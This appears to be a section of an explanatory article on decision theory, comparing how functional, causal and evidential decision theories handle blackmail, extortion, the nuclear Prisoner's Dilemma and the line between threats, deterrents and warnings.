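A reader of his post objected that an FDT agent would pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand were small enough. To see how small, put the cost of ruin at $100,000. Suppose that with probability u the blackmailer writes without considering how the victim will react, and otherwise writes only if it correctly predicts payment. A policy of refusing loses 100,000u on average. A policy of paying a demand of d dollars loses d, because a victim who pays always receives the letter. The FDT agent therefore refuses only if

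u < d/100,000.

It refuses a $1,000 demand if fewer than 1 in 100 blackmailers write regardless, but it refuses a $1 demand only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 do.

Schwarz correctly answered that this still leaves possible cases in which an FDT agent refuses to pay $1. If one blackmailer in a million writes regardless of the agent's policy, a policy of refusing costs 10 cents on average and a policy of paying costs $1. An FDT agent that receives a letter will therefore accept ruin rather than pay a dollar. Such cases are very rare in this calculation, but Schwarz objects to what the agent does in them.

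Another reply, which became well known on Less Wrong, is that the victim can't assume a real letter has arrived. The blackmailer decides whether to write by imagining how the victim would react to a letter. A victim who seems to have received one might therefore be the imagined victim, whose reaction determines whether the blackmailer sends a real letter. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

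The reply is more persuasive if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation of the victim. A victim who can't rule out being the simulation has a causal reason to refuse, since refusing inside the simulation would stop the blackmailer from sending the real letter. The victim has no such reason if the blackmailer relies on gossip about the victim's character.

The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. FDT agents may lose less to blackmail over a lifetime because they receive fewer blackmail letters. Schwarz accepts that this can happen, but would rather compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the problems arose. By that standard, an agent that has received a letter does better if it pays. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

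Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives only limited support to refusing threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* groups it with timeless decision theory because both let an agent consider whether a disposition to refuse would have prevented the threat. But an EDT agent that has read the blackmail letter already knows that the threat was made, so refusing is no longer evidence that it will escape blackmail, and the agent pays the blackmailer.

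Schwarz would deter blackmailers by changing what an agent wants. If an agent that follows causal decision theory is so proud that it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than pay, it will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. A defender of FDT objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy. If a blackmailer would have made the threat regardless of how the agent would respond, the proud agent still refuses, whereas an FDT agent that knows this about the blackmailer pays the dollar.

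### The nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

An FDT agent must therefore judge whether its policy could have affected the threat. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* raises this problem in a game proposed by Yudkowsky. Besides cooperating or defecting, each player can choose Nuke, which gives both −100. The players can read each other's code, or have records of doing what they say they will do. An extortioner threatens to choose Nuke unless the other player cooperates, and defects if they do.

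Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, because it could always behave like one. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock with "defect" painted on it, since it can't respond. An agent should therefore be able to accept offers that benefit both sides, but not be able to give in to threats.

In response, the post describes an extortioner who nukes the rock anyway, which shows its other victims that turning into a rock would not protect them. This extortioner is like a rock that never backs down, so the other player must either give in or face disaster, much as in Chicken.

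With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the extortioner gains 1 from each player who gives in, if the two would otherwise have cooperated. It loses 101 each time it nukes a rock, because it could have had 1 by defecting. By the threatener's test, it therefore needs more than 101 players to give in for every rock it meets. Alice could tolerate two refusers for every person who paid, because she lost little by carrying out her threat.

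A more prudent extortioner would read the other player's code and threaten only those who will give in, wasting nothing on rocks, the players who never do. Two prudent extortioners could cooperate with each other, whereas two reckless ones would nuke each other. But prudence gives other players a reason to become rocks, which the reckless extortioner was trying to prevent.

It matters to the target how the extortioner came to be one. A tailored extortioner adopted its strategy because it predicted that this target would give in, while a fixed extortioner would behave the same way whatever the target's policy. If a tailored extortioner can hide its history, the target can't tell the two apart and has to rely on how common it thinks each kind is.

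Suppose mutual cooperation pays 10, cooperating with a defector pays 2, and Nuke pays −100. Let x be the probability that the opponent is a fixed extortioner. Otherwise the opponent could become a tailored extortioner, but will cooperate if it predicts that the target would refuse. A target that always gives in gets 2 from everyone. One that always refuses gets 10 with probability 1 − x and −100 with probability x, so refusing is better if

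10 − 110x > 2,

which means that x must be below 8/110, or about 7.27%. One reply to the post arrived at the same threshold and considered it much higher than the likely share of fixed extortioners. But the threshold depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation pays 2 and cooperating with a defector pays 0, it falls to about 2%. A target can also give in only some of the time, as with the unfair demands discussed earlier.

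Some extortioners don't fit either description. One may have calculated that nearly all its opponents are causal players who give in, and accepted an occasional disaster with the rest. It never considered this particular target, so that target's refusal alone would not have changed its strategy. But it did consider how targets behave in general, and some supporters of logical decision theories conclude that the target should therefore refuse. On the calculation above, that conclusion holds only if the target's refusal is correlated with enough others to change the extortioner's strategy. With the usual payoffs, one refuser in a hundred is enough to make the strategy unprofitable, but the extortioner also has to estimate that share correctly.

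### Telling a threat from a deterrent or a warning

Players who refuse threats usually still want to heed warnings. A bank may tell a borrower that it will repossess the house if the payments stop. Repossession gets the bank its money back, so c is zero or negative in the threatener's test, and the bank would repossess even if nobody could respond to the announcement. The announcement is therefore a warning, and a borrower who refuses to give in to it will lose the house.

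Threats and deterrents are harder to tell apart, because the speaker would rather not carry out either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tries to distinguish them using a default option, which might be what a player would do if it simply maximized its own utility. Extortion threatens to make the other player worse off than under the default, while retaliation responds to harmful or uncooperative behavior. The page describes the idea as vague.

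Colin's promise to punish a grab can be deterrence or extortion, depending on which split is the default, even though the payoffs are the same. If the default is $7 for Rowena and $13 for Colin, her grab takes $10 that belongs to him, and he is deterring theft. If the default is the split that results when both pursue their own payoffs, $17 for Rowena and $3 for Colin, he is extorting $10 from her.

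Suppose Rowena and Colin both have a policy of resisting threats and carrying out deterrents. If each believes that the larger share is theirs, Rowena grabs it rather than submit to a threat, Colin punishes her as he said he would, and both get nothing.

Asking what each player would do to maximise its own utility may not settle the dispute if they use different decision theories, because they would first have to agree on what maximising utility involves. If Colin follows causal decision theory, he would accept after a grab, so his promise to punish departs from his default. If he follows FDT and Rowena can predict his policy, he maximises his utility by punishing, so he can call punishment his default.

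Another approach is to ask whether most people are better off if a practice exists. Extortion costs its victims more than extortioners gain, whereas retaliation can help people cooperate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also considers laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. If an egoist would not help by default, such a law is technically extortion, but the average person benefits from it. This standard suits people who might either make or receive threats. It gives little guidance to a player who expects only to make them, or to strangers from different societies.

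A threatener can also turn a threat into a warning by changing its preferences. If Colin acquires a taste for revenge worth more than $3 to him, he will prefer to punish a grab. Someone who refuses all threats but heeds warnings then has to ask why he acquired the taste. If he did so to influence people like Rowena, giving in encourages others to acquire the same taste.

### Who can predict whom

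Noncausal reasoning can discourage threats as well as encourage refusal. Under EDT, Alice might regard her own threat as evidence that people like her will threaten her too. With 30% refusers, a threat gains her $550 on average. If she would pay $1,000 when threatened, she should refrain whenever making a threat raises her probability of receiving one by more than 0.55. An updateless Alice could reason that she was once equally likely to be the threatener or the target. Since a threat costs its target $3,700 on average and gains the threatener only $550, she would choose a policy of never making one, provided that others choose as she does.

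The table shows the likely result when neither of these considerations restrains the threatener, assuming that targets did not commit themselves in advance and would be worse off if the threat were carried out than if they gave in.

| Threatener | Target | Who can predict whom | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, unable to commit | Causal or FDT | The target predicts the threatener | The target ignores the threat, and the threatener does not carry it out |
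| Causal, able to commit | Causal or evidential | Each predicts the other | The target pays |
| Causal, able to commit | FDT | The threatener predicts the target | The threatener makes no threat |
| Causal, able to commit | FDT | The threatener knows only that most targets pay | The target pays, unless enough others decide as it does |
| FDT | Causal | The target predicts the threatener | The target pays, although nothing forces the threatener to act |
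| FDT | FDT | Each predicts the other | Unsettled |

When two FDT agents can simulate each other perfectly, the threatener might foresee that the target would refuse, and so make no threat. It is just as plausible that the threatener commits itself and the target foresees this and pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution and leaves it unclear whether better prediction on both sides favours the threatener or the target. If only one side can predict, the advantage may go to the side that can't, as in the demand game. If neither Alice nor Bob can predict the other and both commit themselves, Alice loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000.
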